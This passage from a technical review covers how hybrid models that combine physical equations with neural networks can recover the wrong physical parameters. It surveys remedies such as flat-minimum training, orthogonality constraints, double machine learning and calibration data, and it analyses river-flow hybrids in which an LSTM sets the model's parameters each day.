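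Their remedy replaces the norm penalty with a penalty on the squared overlap between the network's output and each term in the library. They tested it on a simulated pendulum with three extra forces that the library could not express. They scored the recovered equations with F1, which reaches 1 only if an equation contains every true term and no others. The score rose from 0.61 with the norm penalty to 0.93, and the average number of terms fell from 6.8 to 3.6. On one test outside the training conditions, the error in the predicted rates of change fell by more than a factor of 100. But within the training conditions, the error in the forecast states was about twelve times higher.

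On a Duffing oscillator, the F1 score improved only from 0.59 to 0.63. Richter and Kilbertus add that the benefit shrinks when the data are very noisy or when the missing forces resemble terms in the library. For example, at low speeds one of the pendulum's extra forces, 0.15 tanh(dθ/dt), is almost equal to 0.15 dθ/dt, which has the same form as friction. If the network is not allowed to overlap with the friction term, the equation has to absorb this force, which changes the friction coefficient by nearly 0.15. The F1 score would not reflect this error because it depends only on which terms are present, not on their values.

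### Searching for flat minima

The methods described so far depend on how the designer combined the physical and learned parts. Takeishi's 2026 method is meant to work with any design. It assumes that a wrong physical parameter fits the data only if the network's weights are finely tuned, so that a small change to them spoils the fit. With the right parameter, the network has a simpler task, so more weight settings fit the data and the loss is low over a wide, flat region.

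Takeishi adapted sharpness-aware minimisation to look for such regions. At each step, the algorithm finds the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most and computes the gradient at the changed weights. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights and the physical parameters. Training therefore lowers the worst loss within a small radius ρ of the current weights, and the engineer sets ρ.

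The method disturbs only the network's weights. If the loss were also flat in the direction of the physical parameter, many values of that parameter would fit the data, and the data would not be enough to identify the right one. In the pendulum task, disturbing the physical parameter as well raised the error in that parameter from 0.0037 to 0.037.

The earlier example with y = 2x shows when this can work. Let the physical part be θx and the network wx, so that any pair with θ + w = 2 fits perfectly. Disturbing w by ρ raises the loss to ρ²/3 whatever θ is, and flatness does not favour any value. Now give the network two layers, so that its output is w₁w₂x. A change of size ρ in the weights can alter the product by about ρ√(w₁² + w₂²), and the weights have to be larger if the product is larger. At best, the disturbed loss is about

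(2ρ²/3) · |2 − θ|

This is lowest at the correct value, θ = 2. So flatness can identify a parameter, but whether it does depends on the network's architecture, even when the training procedure is the same.

Takeishi gives a mathematical condition that guarantees an idealised version of the method finds the right parameter. Roughly, the extra fine-tuning that a wrong value needs must outweigh any improvement in fit that it brings. Takeishi does not establish when real systems meet this condition. The paper also cites earlier work showing that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum look sharper or flatter without changing any prediction.

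### Results from six tasks

Takeishi compared these methods on four simulated systems and two pieces of laboratory equipment. The table shows the error in the physical parameter for five of the tasks, averaged over five runs. The fourth column gives results for the norm penalty on the first three tasks and for the comparison with a reduced model on the other two. The last column gives results for the version of the flat-minimum method that adjusts the disturbance to the curvature of the loss.

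| Task | True or reference value | Penalty on the weights | Penalty on the residual or on departures from the physics | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, as numbers | 0.667 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| Chemicals that react and diffuse | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Duffing oscillator | 1 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum, as images | 0.667 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
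| Wind tunnel | 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.019 |

For the pendulum recorded as numbers, the norm penalty gave by far the most accurate frequency but the worst forecasts, with about five times the error of the flat-minimum method. A penalty strong enough to correct the frequency apparently also suppressed the friction that the network was supposed to supply. For the flat-minimum method, Takeishi suggests holding the physical parameter constant after training and then retraining the network to improve forecasts. This should also help with the norm penalty.

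In the Duffing task, the norm penalty failed, as the calculation above suggests. The true stiffness and softening were both 1, and the stiffness estimate was off by 0.187. The formula gives an error of that size if the displacements are spread evenly up to about 0.56 in each direction. The forecast errors did not reveal the failure, because they were nearly equal at 0.068 with the norm penalty and 0.064 with the flat-minimum method, whose stiffness estimate was off by only 0.013. Takeishi calls this result interesting but does not explain why flatness leads to the right value here, so it is hard to know whether the method would work for other springs.

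The wind tunnel is the most striking case because the data are real. Two fans move air through a tunnel with a hatch in the middle that can open, and the task is to predict the pressure inside. The physical part of the model relates pressure to the fans' loads, but leaves out the hatch and the time the pressure takes to settle. Its one unknown parameter is a ratio between 0 and 1 that describes the fans' maximum airflow. The reference value is 0.7, and ordinary training gave an error of 0.696, which means it had driven the ratio almost to zero. The flat-minimum method cut this error to 0.019. The forecast error hardly changed, falling from 53.1 to 50.9, so the forecasts alone would have given little reason to suspect that the first model's ratio was meaningless.

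In the sixth task, the hybrid had to predict images of coloured light that had passed through polarising filters. The overall scale of its nine physical parameters cannot be determined, so Takeishi scored only their proportions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Ordinary training scored 0.76, the comparison with a reduced model 0.96 and the flat-minimum method 0.98. The flat-minimum method's image error was about 11% higher than ordinary training's.

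Takeishi writes that the older methods did not work well when the two parts were not simply added. This held for the pendulum images, where the reduced model barely improved on ordinary training's error of 0.122, but in the wind and light tunnels the reduced model achieved most of the improvement. No method was best at recovering the parameters in every task, and the plain penalty on the weights worked best for the reacting chemicals.

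These are also best-case figures. Every method has a setting to tune, such as the strength of a penalty or the radius ρ. Because forecast error is a poor guide to parameter error, Takeishi reported the model with the lowest parameter error for every method. This requires knowing the true parameters, which an engineer with a new machine does not know. The flat-minimum method may be less affected than the others, since its parameter errors changed little across the usual range of ρ.

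### Checking what a penalty prefers

Each of these methods returns a single parameter value without showing how strongly the penalty favoured it. In *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, Takeishi and Kalousis (2022) suggest looking at the whole range of values before choosing one. They give the network the physical parameters as extra inputs and draw new random values for them throughout training. The trained network can then complete the forecast for any plausible parameter values, so the researcher can plot the penalty against the parameter without retraining.

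One test uses data from y = sin x + cos x and a physical part of the form a·sin(x + c). The norm penalty has one clear minimum near a = √2 and c = π/4, where the physical part reproduces the whole curve, since √2 sin(x + π/4) equals sin x + cos x. But if the known process is really sin x, and cos x comes from something else, then minimizing the norm penalty doesn't recover the correct values, a = 1 and c = 0.

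A penalty on the overlap between the two parts allows them, along with every other pair that satisfies a = √2 cos(c − π/4). Also requiring the two parts to be equally large leaves only two pairs. The physical part is sin x in one and cos x in the other, and both pairs fit the data equally well.

For simulated chemicals, the norm penalty was not lowest at the true diffusion coefficients. Multiplying the norm by the overlap gave a penalty with one of its low points at the true values. Takeishi and Kalousis do not recommend this combination, because they needed the true values to tell that it had worked.

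The plots are more useful for showing which parameters to distrust. In real measurements of plankton and the tiny animals that eat them, the norm penalty barely changed as the prey's growth rate varied, and the authors advise against immediately interpreting the estimate of that rate. A sharp minimum is weaker evidence, because it can be in the wrong place, as it is for the Duffing spring.

### Smaller networks

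Another method limits the network before training by keeping it small. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) consider only networks with at least four observations per adjustable parameter. They fit each candidate and calculate a confidence interval for every weight and physical parameter. They then rank the networks by accuracy, size and interval width, and may remove weights that are both small and uncertain.

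In tests on a simulated oscillator, with no physical part in the model, a conventional network with 1,362 adjustable parameters had errors of about 12% and 14% from a new starting point. The network the procedure selected had 32 parameters and errors of about 4%. In a hybrid version, where one equation was known and a network supplied the other, the widest confidence interval was 881% of the estimated value. Using two different starting points without adding data cut this to 278%, and removing weak weights cut it to 84%.

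This approach would detect the ambiguity in the example where a single weight w cancels any error in θ, because the confidence intervals for both would be infinite. It offers less protection against bias. If the network is too small to represent the missing physics, the fitted physical parameters will partly compensate for it, and the confidence intervals won't reveal this, as in the simple machine example.

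### When the physics is inadequate

Some engineers may prefer a hybrid model that fails visibly when its equations are wrong. In *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, Kuang and Lin (2024) argue that a powerful network should not be able to hide mistaken physics. They propose that the learned residual must be unable to imitate the physical model, and that adding it must not change the physical parameter obtained by fitting the equations alone. They meet both criteria by making the residual orthogonal to the physical model's output and to that output's derivative with respect to the parameter.

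Kuang and Lin's example is a pendulum driven by a motor. The physical part is the linear approximation for small swings, in which the pull of gravity is proportional to the angle θ instead of sin θ. A linear system driven by a steady wave responds at the same frequency as the wave, so they built a residual that, under such a drive, can respond only at three times that frequency, five times, and so on. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over a long recording, so the residual here can't reproduce any of the motion that the linear equation explains.

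With a moderate motor torque, the physical model's predictions on new data missed the true motion by 12.45%, and the hybrid's by 6.25%. Refitting the damping after subtracting the residual changed the estimate by only 0.0003, or 0.047%, so the residual no longer shifts it much. The absolute and percentage changes together imply an estimate of about 0.64, but the simulated pendulum's damping ratio was 0.5. The estimate is stable because it comes from fitting the linear equation alone, and that fit is also the source of its bias.

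With a torque two and a half times as large, the pendulum swung over the top, which the linear equation cannot describe. The mismatch on new data was 88.76% for the physical model and 81.83% for the hybrid. Kuang and Lin count the hybrid's poor fit as a success, because a fully flexible network could have fitted the motion closely. The model would then have been accurate but included a damping ratio from an equation that no longer applied.

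## Measurements and interventions that pin down the physical part

Penalties on a residual's size, overlap or sharpness only favor some models over others that fit the data equally well. Extra information can show which of those models is right. In the example y = 2x, the hybrid model predicts perfectly whenever θ + w = 2. If an engineer can measure the physical part's output, θx, at a single input, they can calculate θ from that measurement and then w from the original data.

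### Measuring the parameter in a few cases

Sometimes people can measure a parameter in only a few cases. Doctors can measure cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, by injecting cold fluid and recording the temperature downstream. This is invasive, so they would prefer to estimate cardiac output from the blood pressure wave in an artery. A simulator can compute such a wave from the heart rate and cardiac output, but the simulated waves differ from real ones.

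Wehenkel and others developed RoPE for this situation. It needs a calibration set of real recordings with measured parameters. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. First, the simulator runs many times with random parameters. One network learns to compress each simulated recording into a short list of numbers, and a second learns to turn that list into a probability distribution over the parameters. The simulator then runs with the measured parameters from each calibration case, so that each real recording is paired with a simulated one that has the same parameters. A copy of the first network trains on these pairs until its list for each real recording nearly matches the list for the simulated one.

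To estimate parameters for new patients, RoPE matches a batch of their recordings to a fresh set of simulations, keeping the total distance between matched lists small. A recording can match several simulations with different weights, and its estimate is the weighted average of those simulations' parameter distributions.

This average is correct only if a real recording contains no information about the parameters that the matching simulation lacks. *Inferring Optical Tissue Properties from Photoplethysmography using Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2025) relies on the same independence assumption. The assumption would fail for pendulums if those with longer rods also had stiffer pivots, because how quickly the swing dies away would then carry information about the rod that a frictionless simulation leaves out. Nobody can fully verify the assumption, but an engineer can set aside some of the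 calibration cases and compare their estimated parameters with the measured ones.

Senouf and colleagues changed RoPE to handle one new recording at a time. Their version also learns from real recordings whose parameters were not measured. They tested it with 10 to 1,000 calibration cases on a simulated damped pendulum, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, and scored each method by the probability it gave to the true parameters. Their version beat RoPE when RoPE also received one recording at a time, and with larger calibration sets it matched or beat RoPE working on a full batch. A method that used no calibration cases failed completely when the simulator was badly wrong.

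Using data from 350 patients, they also estimated heart rate and cardiac output with 200 calibration cases. Their version scored best, though it was slightly overconfident. The reference values were uncertain because the times in hospital records do not line up exactly with the pressure recordings.

A few hundred measured cases are not always enough. *MA-SBI* (2026) reports testing a re-implementation of RoPE on a standard benchmark with 500 calibration cases. A classifier could tell the re-implementation's parameter distributions from the correct ones about 90% of the time, where 50% is chance. Matching 200 recordings at once instead of 12 reduced this only to 86%. The original code was not public, so the re-implementation may differ from it.

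Measuring more of the system's motion can also help identify the parameters, but it is not enough by itself. Zhou and Köhler (2026), in *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, fit vehicle models when sensors record only part of the car's state. They assume that if the parameters were known, recent measurements without noise would determine the rest of the state. In racing simulations, their method accurately recovered the physical parameters of the tyre forces, but they leave open whether the estimates converge to the true values in general.

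### Changing the system in a known way

An engineer who cannot measure ω₀ may still be able to change it by a known factor. Suppose that the physical part supplies a restoring pull of θ per unit of sin θ-angle, the learned part supplies w, and the recordings show a total of 1. Cutting the rod to a quarter of its length multiplies the physical part's share by 4, and new recordings show a total of 4. This gives two equations:

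θ + w = 1,  4θ + w = 4

The only solution is θ = 1 and w = 0. The calculation assumes that shortening the rod leaves w unchanged. A third rod length would test this, because the same θ and w would have to fit all three totals.

Doctors rarely know the effect of a treatment this precisely, but they often know which of several treatments has the largest effect. *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) used this knowledge in models of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. People with the condition often take insulin, which lowers glucose, around the time they eat carbohydrates, which raise it. A model trained only to predict can therefore attribute the effect of one to the other.

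Zou and colleagues illustrate the problem with the equation dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is always about 1.5 times x₁. The combined effect of the two inputs is then about −0.5x₁. An equation with −2x₁ + x₂ gives the same total, since −2 + 1.5 is also −0.5, but has both signs wrong. No amount of data with this fixed ratio could distinguish the two equations.

Their remedy is to ask the model about interventions during training. The model simulates the same exercise session three times, for example with 0, 50 and 100 grams of carbohydrate afterwards. Everyone knows that 100 grams should give the highest average glucose, so the loss rises if the model ranks another option first:

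Loss = (1 − α) · (prediction error) + α · (ranking error)

The real data covered 143 exercise sessions by 78 people, and the task was to predict glucose for the half hour after exercise. When α was 0, most of the hybrid models and ordinary networks picked the wrong intervention about as often as random guessing among three options would (67%). Raising α cut these errors sharply, and the hybrid models' predictions stayed about as accurate over a wide range of α.

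A ranking constrains a model much less than a known factor does. A model in which 100 grams of carbohydrate raises glucose by a tenth of the true amount still ranks the options correctly. The ranking error is only a penalty, so it does not guarantee correct rankings for new patients. Most of the tests used the same kinds of intervention as the training, with the correct answers taken from medical knowledge instead of measured outcomes. However, models trained on insulin and carbohydrates separately also got better at ranking combinations of the two.

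### Giving the two parts different inputs

An engineer can sometimes separate the physical part from the network's part without a new experiment by withholding the physical part's inputs from the network. In the example y = 2x, a network that doesn't receive x cannot learn the residual (2 − θ)x, so θ has to be 2.

In *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence*, Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts set out three assumptions that make the physical part easy to recover. The true response is the sum of the known and unknown effects, the two effects depend on different inputs, and those inputs are statistically independent. If all three hold, even fitting the equation first and the network afterwards gives the right physical part, up to a constant, as the amount of data grows.

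Without independence, this two-stage fit can give the physical coefficient the wrong sign. Claes and colleagues generated data from y = −0.5x₀ + x₁ plus noise, with x₀ and x₁ strongly correlated, and treated −0.5x₀ as the physical part. Fitting y to x₀ alone also captures the part of x₁ that varies with x₀. With a covariance of 2.25 and a variance of 2 for x₀, the expected coefficient is −0.5 + 2.25/2, or about +0.6, instead of −0.5.

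They propose a method based on partial dependence. A network first learns to predict y from all the inputs. The computer then sets x₀ to one value in every record, leaves the other inputs as they were, and averages the network's predictions. Repeating this for many values of x₀ gives a curve, and the physical equation is fitted to the curve instead of to y. If the first two assumptions hold and the network is accurate, the curve has the shape of the true physical effect, even when the inputs are correlated. The table gives average results with neural networks trained on 50 records:

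| Training method | Prediction error | Error in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equation first, then network | 0.30 | 224% |
| Alternating between the two | 0.30 | 187% |
| Alternating, with x₀ withheld from the network | 0.31 | 16% |
| Partial dependence | 0.30 | 26% |

As with the wind tunnel, the prediction errors give no hint of which coefficient to trust.

For a damped pendulum, gravity depends on the angle and friction on the speed, so the two terms have different inputs. Partial dependence reduced the squared error in the gravity term to 0.000024, compared with 0.0055 for Yin and colleagues' smallest-residual method. For chemicals that react and diffuse, both effects depend on the same concentrations, and partial dependence gave an error of 0.0016, more than a hundred times the error of joint training with no penalty.

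Correlation between the inputs is easy to check in the data, but it is harder to check whether the missing effect depends on the physical part's inputs. A missing effect with the same form as the physical equation does not show up in the fit. The softening Duffing spring also violates the assumption, because its missing term, βv³, depends on the same displacement as the known term.

### Double machine learning

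Soil and plants release more carbon dioxide when they are warmer. Ecologists describe this with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which respiration grows when the temperature rises by 10 degrees:

R = R_b × Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

R_b is the base respiration at a reference temperature T_ref, and it changes with the season. In a hybrid model, a network computes R_b while training adjusts Q₁₀. In *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) point out that if the network also receives the temperature, Q₁₀ can take any positive value. If the true value is 1.5, the model can fit the data equally well with 3, because the network can multiply R_b by 0.5^((T − T_ref)/10) to compensate.

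Withholding temperature from the network removes this ambiguity, but temperature still follows the seasons, so errors in the network's seasonal pattern can distort Q₁₀. Double machine learning, a method from econometrics, reduces this distortion. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a sum:

log R = log R_b + f(T) × log Q₁₀, where f(T) = (T − T_ref)/10

The method then has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict log R from the season, without using the temperature.
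2. Train another model to predict f(T) from the season.
3. Subtract each prediction from the measured value. This leaves how much warmer each night was than usual for the season, and how much more the ecosystem respired than usual.
4. Fit a straight line through the origin to these leftovers. Its slope is log Q₁₀.

Suppose a night is 5 degrees warmer than usual and respiration is 22% higher. The temperature difference is 0.5 in units of 10 degrees, and the difference in log respiration is ln 1.22, or about 0.2. Dividing the second by the first gives a slope of about 0.4, so Q₁₀ is e^0.4, or about 1.5.

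The unknown function R_b cancels in step 3 because it depends only on the season and appears on both sides of the subtraction. Moderate errors in the first two models have little effect on the slope, since that effect shrinks roughly with the square of their size. This guarantee requires the first two steps and the last one to use different parts of the data, which can then swap roles so that all the data is used. Once Q₁₀ is fixed, a network can learn everything else, even with temperature as an input, because its training can no longer change Q₁₀.

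Cohrs and colleagues first tested this on simulated respiration with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, using real temperatures from a measuring tower at Neustift in Austria. Ordinary joint training, with temperature among the network's inputs, gave average estimates between 2.1 and 2.3, and more data hardly narrowed their spread. When temperature was not an input, estimates from both joint training and double machine learning approached 1.5, but double machine learning needed less data. Dropout, which randomly disconnects parts of a network during training, barely affected double machine learning but made joint training overestimate Q₁₀ substantially with few data.

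The next test used 4,331 real measurements taken at night, when there is no photosynthesis and the tower records only respiration. Joint training gave an average Q₁₀ of 2.82 with temperature as a network input and 1.32 without it, while double machine learning gave 1.41. Most of the change therefore came from withholding temperature from the network. The true value is unknown, but an earlier study of many ecosystems found about 1.41 ± 0.1. That study also corrected for the seasons, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a direct measurement would be.

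The method's guarantee depends on a causal diagram, which states what influences what. Every important common cause of temperature and respiration has to be measured and included. Researchers can use the data to check whether enough temperature variation remains after step 3, but not to confirm that no common cause is missing. The diagram also affects what Q₁₀ means. Cohrs and colleagues included the dryness of the air, which temperature itself influences, so their estimate from the real data leaves out any effect of warmth that acts through dryness. An ecologist who omitted dryness would be estimating a different quantity, also called Q₁₀.

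### Observing many settings

A parameter that nobody can measure or deliberately change may still differ between systems of the same kind. Comparing those systems can reveal the differences, but not the parameter's value in each system. Suppose several pendulums have unknown physical pulls θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and share the same learned part w. The recordings give the sums θ₁ + w and θ₂ + w, and so the difference θ₁ − θ₂. But adding 0.2 to every θ and subtracting 0.2 from w leaves all the sums unchanged.

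*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about a more flexible case, in which the learned part has its own hidden variables that differ between settings. One example is a pendulum with friction and a periodic outside force. The physical part contains only gravity, with its frequency ω. The learned part has three hidden variables, which should capture the friction and the force's strength and frequency.

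In ordinary training, a model infers the hidden variables from a recording and then reproduces that same recording. The network can scramble the variables and unscramble them again without affecting the result. Ye and colleagues instead give the model a few other recordings of the same pendulum, with different starting positions, and train it to predict a new one. The theorem says that the hidden variables are then identifiable up to a linear transformation, under these conditions:

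- The measurement noise does not completely erase any component of the signal. Ordinary bell-curve noise meets this condition.
- The hidden variables follow distributions of a suitably smooth type, which the designer chooses.
- Different hidden values always produce different recordings, apart from noise.
- The data include enough sufficiently different settings. With d hidden variables, each described by a mean and a variance, the minimum is 2d + 1.

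For the forced pendulum, the minimum is seven settings. In the proof, each setting gives one equation, and subtracting the first from the others leaves six equations for the six means and variances. In a test that increased the number of settings, the correlation between the learned and true variables passed 0.85 at seven settings and levelled off from eight.

An engineer can count the settings, but usually has to guess the number of hidden variables in real equipment. Ye and colleagues used the true number in the simulations. The engineer also has to know which recordings come from the same setting. The third condition is the most demanding, because it rules out ambiguity between the two parts. The shared pendulums above violate it, since different combinations of θ and w give the same recordings.

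The theorem also covers only the learned part's hidden variables. Ye and colleagues expect the physical parameter to benefit indirectly, and their results on simulated data are mixed. The table gives the mean squared error in that parameter:

| System | Smallest residual | Comparison with a reduced model | Several recordings per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pendulum | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
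| Heat that spreads and drifts | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Double pendulum | 0.458 | 0.397 | 0.385 |

The improvement for the double pendulum is only about 3%, but predictions improved much more. For the forced pendulum, the prediction error from a new starting position fell from 1.74 with the reduced-model method to 0.07, although both methods reproduced the original recordings about equally well. The hidden variables were still not individually readable. Their correlation with the true quantities was 0.99 after the best linear transformation, but only 0.55 when each variable had to match a single quantity.

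*APIC* (2026) applies the same idea to Kennedy and O'Hagan's calibration, learning from many related systems how to divide each one's behaviour between its parameters and the discrepancy. It still requires a suitable form for the discrepancy and plenty of simulated training data.

Ye's co-authors extended the method to the heart in *HAPI-EP* (Vadhavkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which models the electrical wave that makes the heart contract. Known equations with one adjustable parameter, *a*, describe how each patch of muscle fires and recovers. A network learns how the signal spreads between patches, which depends on tissue properties that are hard to measure.

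The experiments used three simulated human hearts, with three speeds of spreading and four values of a, spaced 0.02 apart from 0.08 to 0.14. The model inferred a from some recordings and predicted others that started elsewhere in the heart. Its typical error in a was about 0.004, compared with 0.014 for a method trained to reproduce its own input and 0.020 for the smallest-residual method, which could therefore easily confuse neighbouring values. On values of a absent from training, the model's typical error was still only about 0.006. These conditions were favourable, though, because the simulated hearts obeyed exactly the same firing equations as the model's physical part.

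Vadhavkar and colleagues also used recordings from dog hearts stimulated at four sites. They fitted the model to the recordings from three sites and predicted the fourth. Compared with the smallest-residual method, their predictions of when each point fired had 47% lower error, but their predictions of when it recovered had 22% higher error. The true value of a in these hearts is unknown, so the recordings can be used to check the model's predictions but not its estimate of a.

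## Networks that set the parameters of a river-flow model

In the heart model, a network supplied one term of the equations. Many river-flow models instead keep the equations fixed and use a network only to set their parameters. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart tested whether this protects the physics by replacing the physics with something absurd and measuring how much worse the forecasts became.

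### Rivers as buckets

A catchment, or basin, is the land that drains to one point on a river. The simplest model treats it as a leaking bucket:

dS/dt = P − E − Q,  Q = S/k

S is the stored water in millimetres, averaged over the catchment. Rain P fills the bucket, while evaporation E and the river's flow Q empty it, all in millimetres per day. The recession time k, in days, sets how slowly the bucket drains. If the catchment stores 100 mm and k is 50 days, the river carries 2 mm a day, and its flow falls by about 2% a day in dry weather. A river fed by groundwater has a large k, and one that floods and subsides quickly has a small k.

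Practical models combine several buckets. For *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) used one with five stores and eight parameters, a slightly altered version of a widely used model called HBV. Snow builds up in one store and melts faster in warmer weather. When a lot of water arrives at once, the excess goes to a fast-flow store and the rest enters the soil. The soil loses water to evaporation and passes some of the incoming water on:

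outflow = inflow × (S/S_max)^β

S_max is the soil's capacity. If the soil is half full and β is 2, a quarter of the incoming water flows on into two stores, one for shallow underground flow and one for slow groundwater flow. The river's flow is the sum of the releases from the fast, shallow and slow stores, each of which has its own recession time.

Hydrologists usually score forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

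NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the river's average flow scores 0. A score of 0.84 means the mean squared error is 16% of the flow's variance.

### Resetting the parameters every day

The network in these hybrids is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a time series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Each of its cells holds a number c and updates it daily:

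c ← f × c + i × g

The network computes f, i and g from the day's inputs and its previous output. Both f and i lie between 0 and 1, and a cell whose f stays close to 1 can retain information for months. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that a cell resembles a bucket, which also keeps a fraction of its contents each day and takes in something new. But the fraction an LSTM cell keeps can change daily, and the cell's contents have no unit. Each cell passes on a number between −1 and 1, called its hidden state.

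Acuña Espinoza and colleagues gave an LSTM with 64 cells the daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, along with 22 fixed facts about each catchment, such as its area and soil type. For each day, the LSTM returned eight numbers, one for each parameter of the river model. A formula converted each number to a value within a permitted range, such as 20 to 700 mm for the soil's capacity. Without these ranges, the LSTM did not find parameters that made the river model work. The river model used that day's parameters to compute the flow, and training adjusted the LSTM's weights to reduce only the error in the flow.

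There are physical reasons to let parameters change. Wet soil conducts water better than dry soil, for instance, and hydrologists have long fitted separate parameters to different seasons. But daily changes give the network a great deal of freedom. With the single bucket, it can produce almost any flow Q* by choosing

k = S/Q*

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues allowed the recession time, k, to range from 1 to 500 days in their single-bucket model. If the bucket holds 100 mm of water, the river can therefore carry anything from 0.2 to 100 mm that day, so the network can control the flow by changing k each day. The equations still prevent the river from carrying water that never fell, but this limit is loose because a second daily parameter multiplies evaporation by anything from 0 to 1.5.

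### An absurd model as a control

The researchers trained the hybrid on records from 669 British catchments for 1980 to 1997 and tested it on 1998 to 2008. They then repeated the experiment with two worse river models, the single bucket and one they named NonSense. NonSense moves water in an order that real catchments do not follow. It sends all rain and melted snow into the slow groundwater store first, then into the shallow underground store, and finally into the soil, from which it reaches the river.

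They also fitted each river model without a network, separately for each catchment and with parameters that were constant over time. The table gives median scores across the catchments. The last column, on soil moisture, is for the models that include an LSTM.

| River model | NSE with constant parameters | NSE with an LSTM | Correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stores | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
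| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd order of stores | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None | – | 0.87 | 0.90, using a probe |

With constant parameters, the sound model beats the absurd one by 0.25. When an LSTM resets the parameters, the gap shrinks to 0.04, and the single bucket beats both. The absurd hybrid even beats the sound model with constant parameters in 60% of catchments. A hydrologist who used the accuracy of such hybrids to choose between theories of a catchment would pick the single bucket, which leaves out most of what hydrologists know about catchments.

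The absurd hybrid did this partly by reducing the effect of its misplaced stores. Training pushed the recession times of the first two stores down to the lowest permitted values, so that water passed through them as quickly as possible. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues note that allowing a wider range of values might have improved the hybrid's score further.

The equations in the river models leave out dams and water extraction, which could have put those models at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore compared scores on 60 catchments with little human interference as well. The pattern was the same, with medians of 0.87 for the sound hybrid, 0.88 for the bucket, 0.82 for the absurd model and 0.88 for the LSTM alone.

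### Why soil moisture was a weak test

The sound hybrid also computes soil moisture, which it was not trained to predict. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in its soil store with ERA5-Land, a gridded reconstruction of past conditions on land. The median correlation was 0.86, but this is weak evidence that the soil store kept its meaning, because the absurd hybrid reached 0.85 with its soil store at the wrong end of the model. The five-store model without a network also reached 0.86, so the daily resets made no visible difference to this score.

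The researchers explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. A water store that fills in wet weather and dries out in warm weather will roughly track real soil moisture, wherever it is in the model.

Correlation is also insensitive to many errors. It is unaffected if a store holds half or twice as much water as the real soil, and it can stay high despite poor timing when both series follow the seasons. Two identical yearly sine waves still have a correlation of 0.87 when one runs 30 days behind the other. A referee objected that correlation is a weak measure for cyclic data and that ERA5-Land is computed, not observed. In their reply, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues agreed about ERA5-Land but defended correlation because they wanted to compare the pattern of change, not the amounts. Subtracting the average seasonal cycle from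 both series first would make the test stricter, because the model would have to reproduce unusually wet and dry spells.

The LSTM alone has no soil store, but researchers can probe its cells for the same information. In 2022 Lees and others trained an LSTM to predict flow in British catchments, then fitted a probe to estimate soil moisture from the cells' contents. The probe's estimates had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land, higher than for any of the hybrids.

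This comparison favours the probe because it was fitted to soil moisture data and the hybrids were not. A probe cannot be trained for a variable that has no such data. But Acuña Espinoza and colleagues accept that a probe can be a simple linear model that needs few data points, which reduces the hybrid's advantage. They conclude that the main remaining benefit of hybrids of this kind is access to variables they were not trained on, since the physics did not improve the forecasts.

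Plots of the daily parameters gave a clearer sign of trouble. In one catchment, the soil's capacity and β rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, which holds water back in summer and releases it in winter. Soil capacity is supposed to be a property of the ground, so a capacity that shrinks every winter is really regulating the flow. In another catchment, most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly, and the network had raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain four times as large as in the first catchment. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that a perfect river model would not need its parameters to change, so their movement is a sign of misfit.

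### Entropy as a measure of compensation

The same group turned this idea into a number. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, use entropy, which measures how widely a set of values is spread. If p(x) is the probability density of a quantity, its entropy is

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

A quantity spread evenly over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w. This is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for a width of 0.1, and falls towards minus infinity as the quantity becomes constant. If the equations describe the catchment well, the parameters should hardly change and their entropy should be low. The entropy should be higher if the equations are wrong, because the LSTM then has to vary the parameters to compensate.

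Álvarez Chaves and colleagues first measured the entropy of the parameters. These measurements were hard to compare between models with different numbers of parameters, because adding a parameter that barely changes lowers the combined entropy. So they measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead. For the British catchments, every model used 64 hidden states, so each day is a point in a 64-dimensional space. The method estimates entropy from the distances between neighbouring points.

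The reference is an LSTM with the same number of hidden states that predicts the flow without a river model. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues interpret lower entropy in a hybrid than in this reference as a sign that the hybrid's equations make the task easier, and higher entropy as a sign that they make it harder.

A test of the measure used simulated rivers, with real rainfall but flow computed from a known equation, Q = S^β/k, where β = 1.2 and k = 24. A hybrid with the same equation kept its parameters almost constant and recovered the true values. The loss depended only on the flow and did not penalise changes in the parameters, so training produced this result without a rule requiring it.

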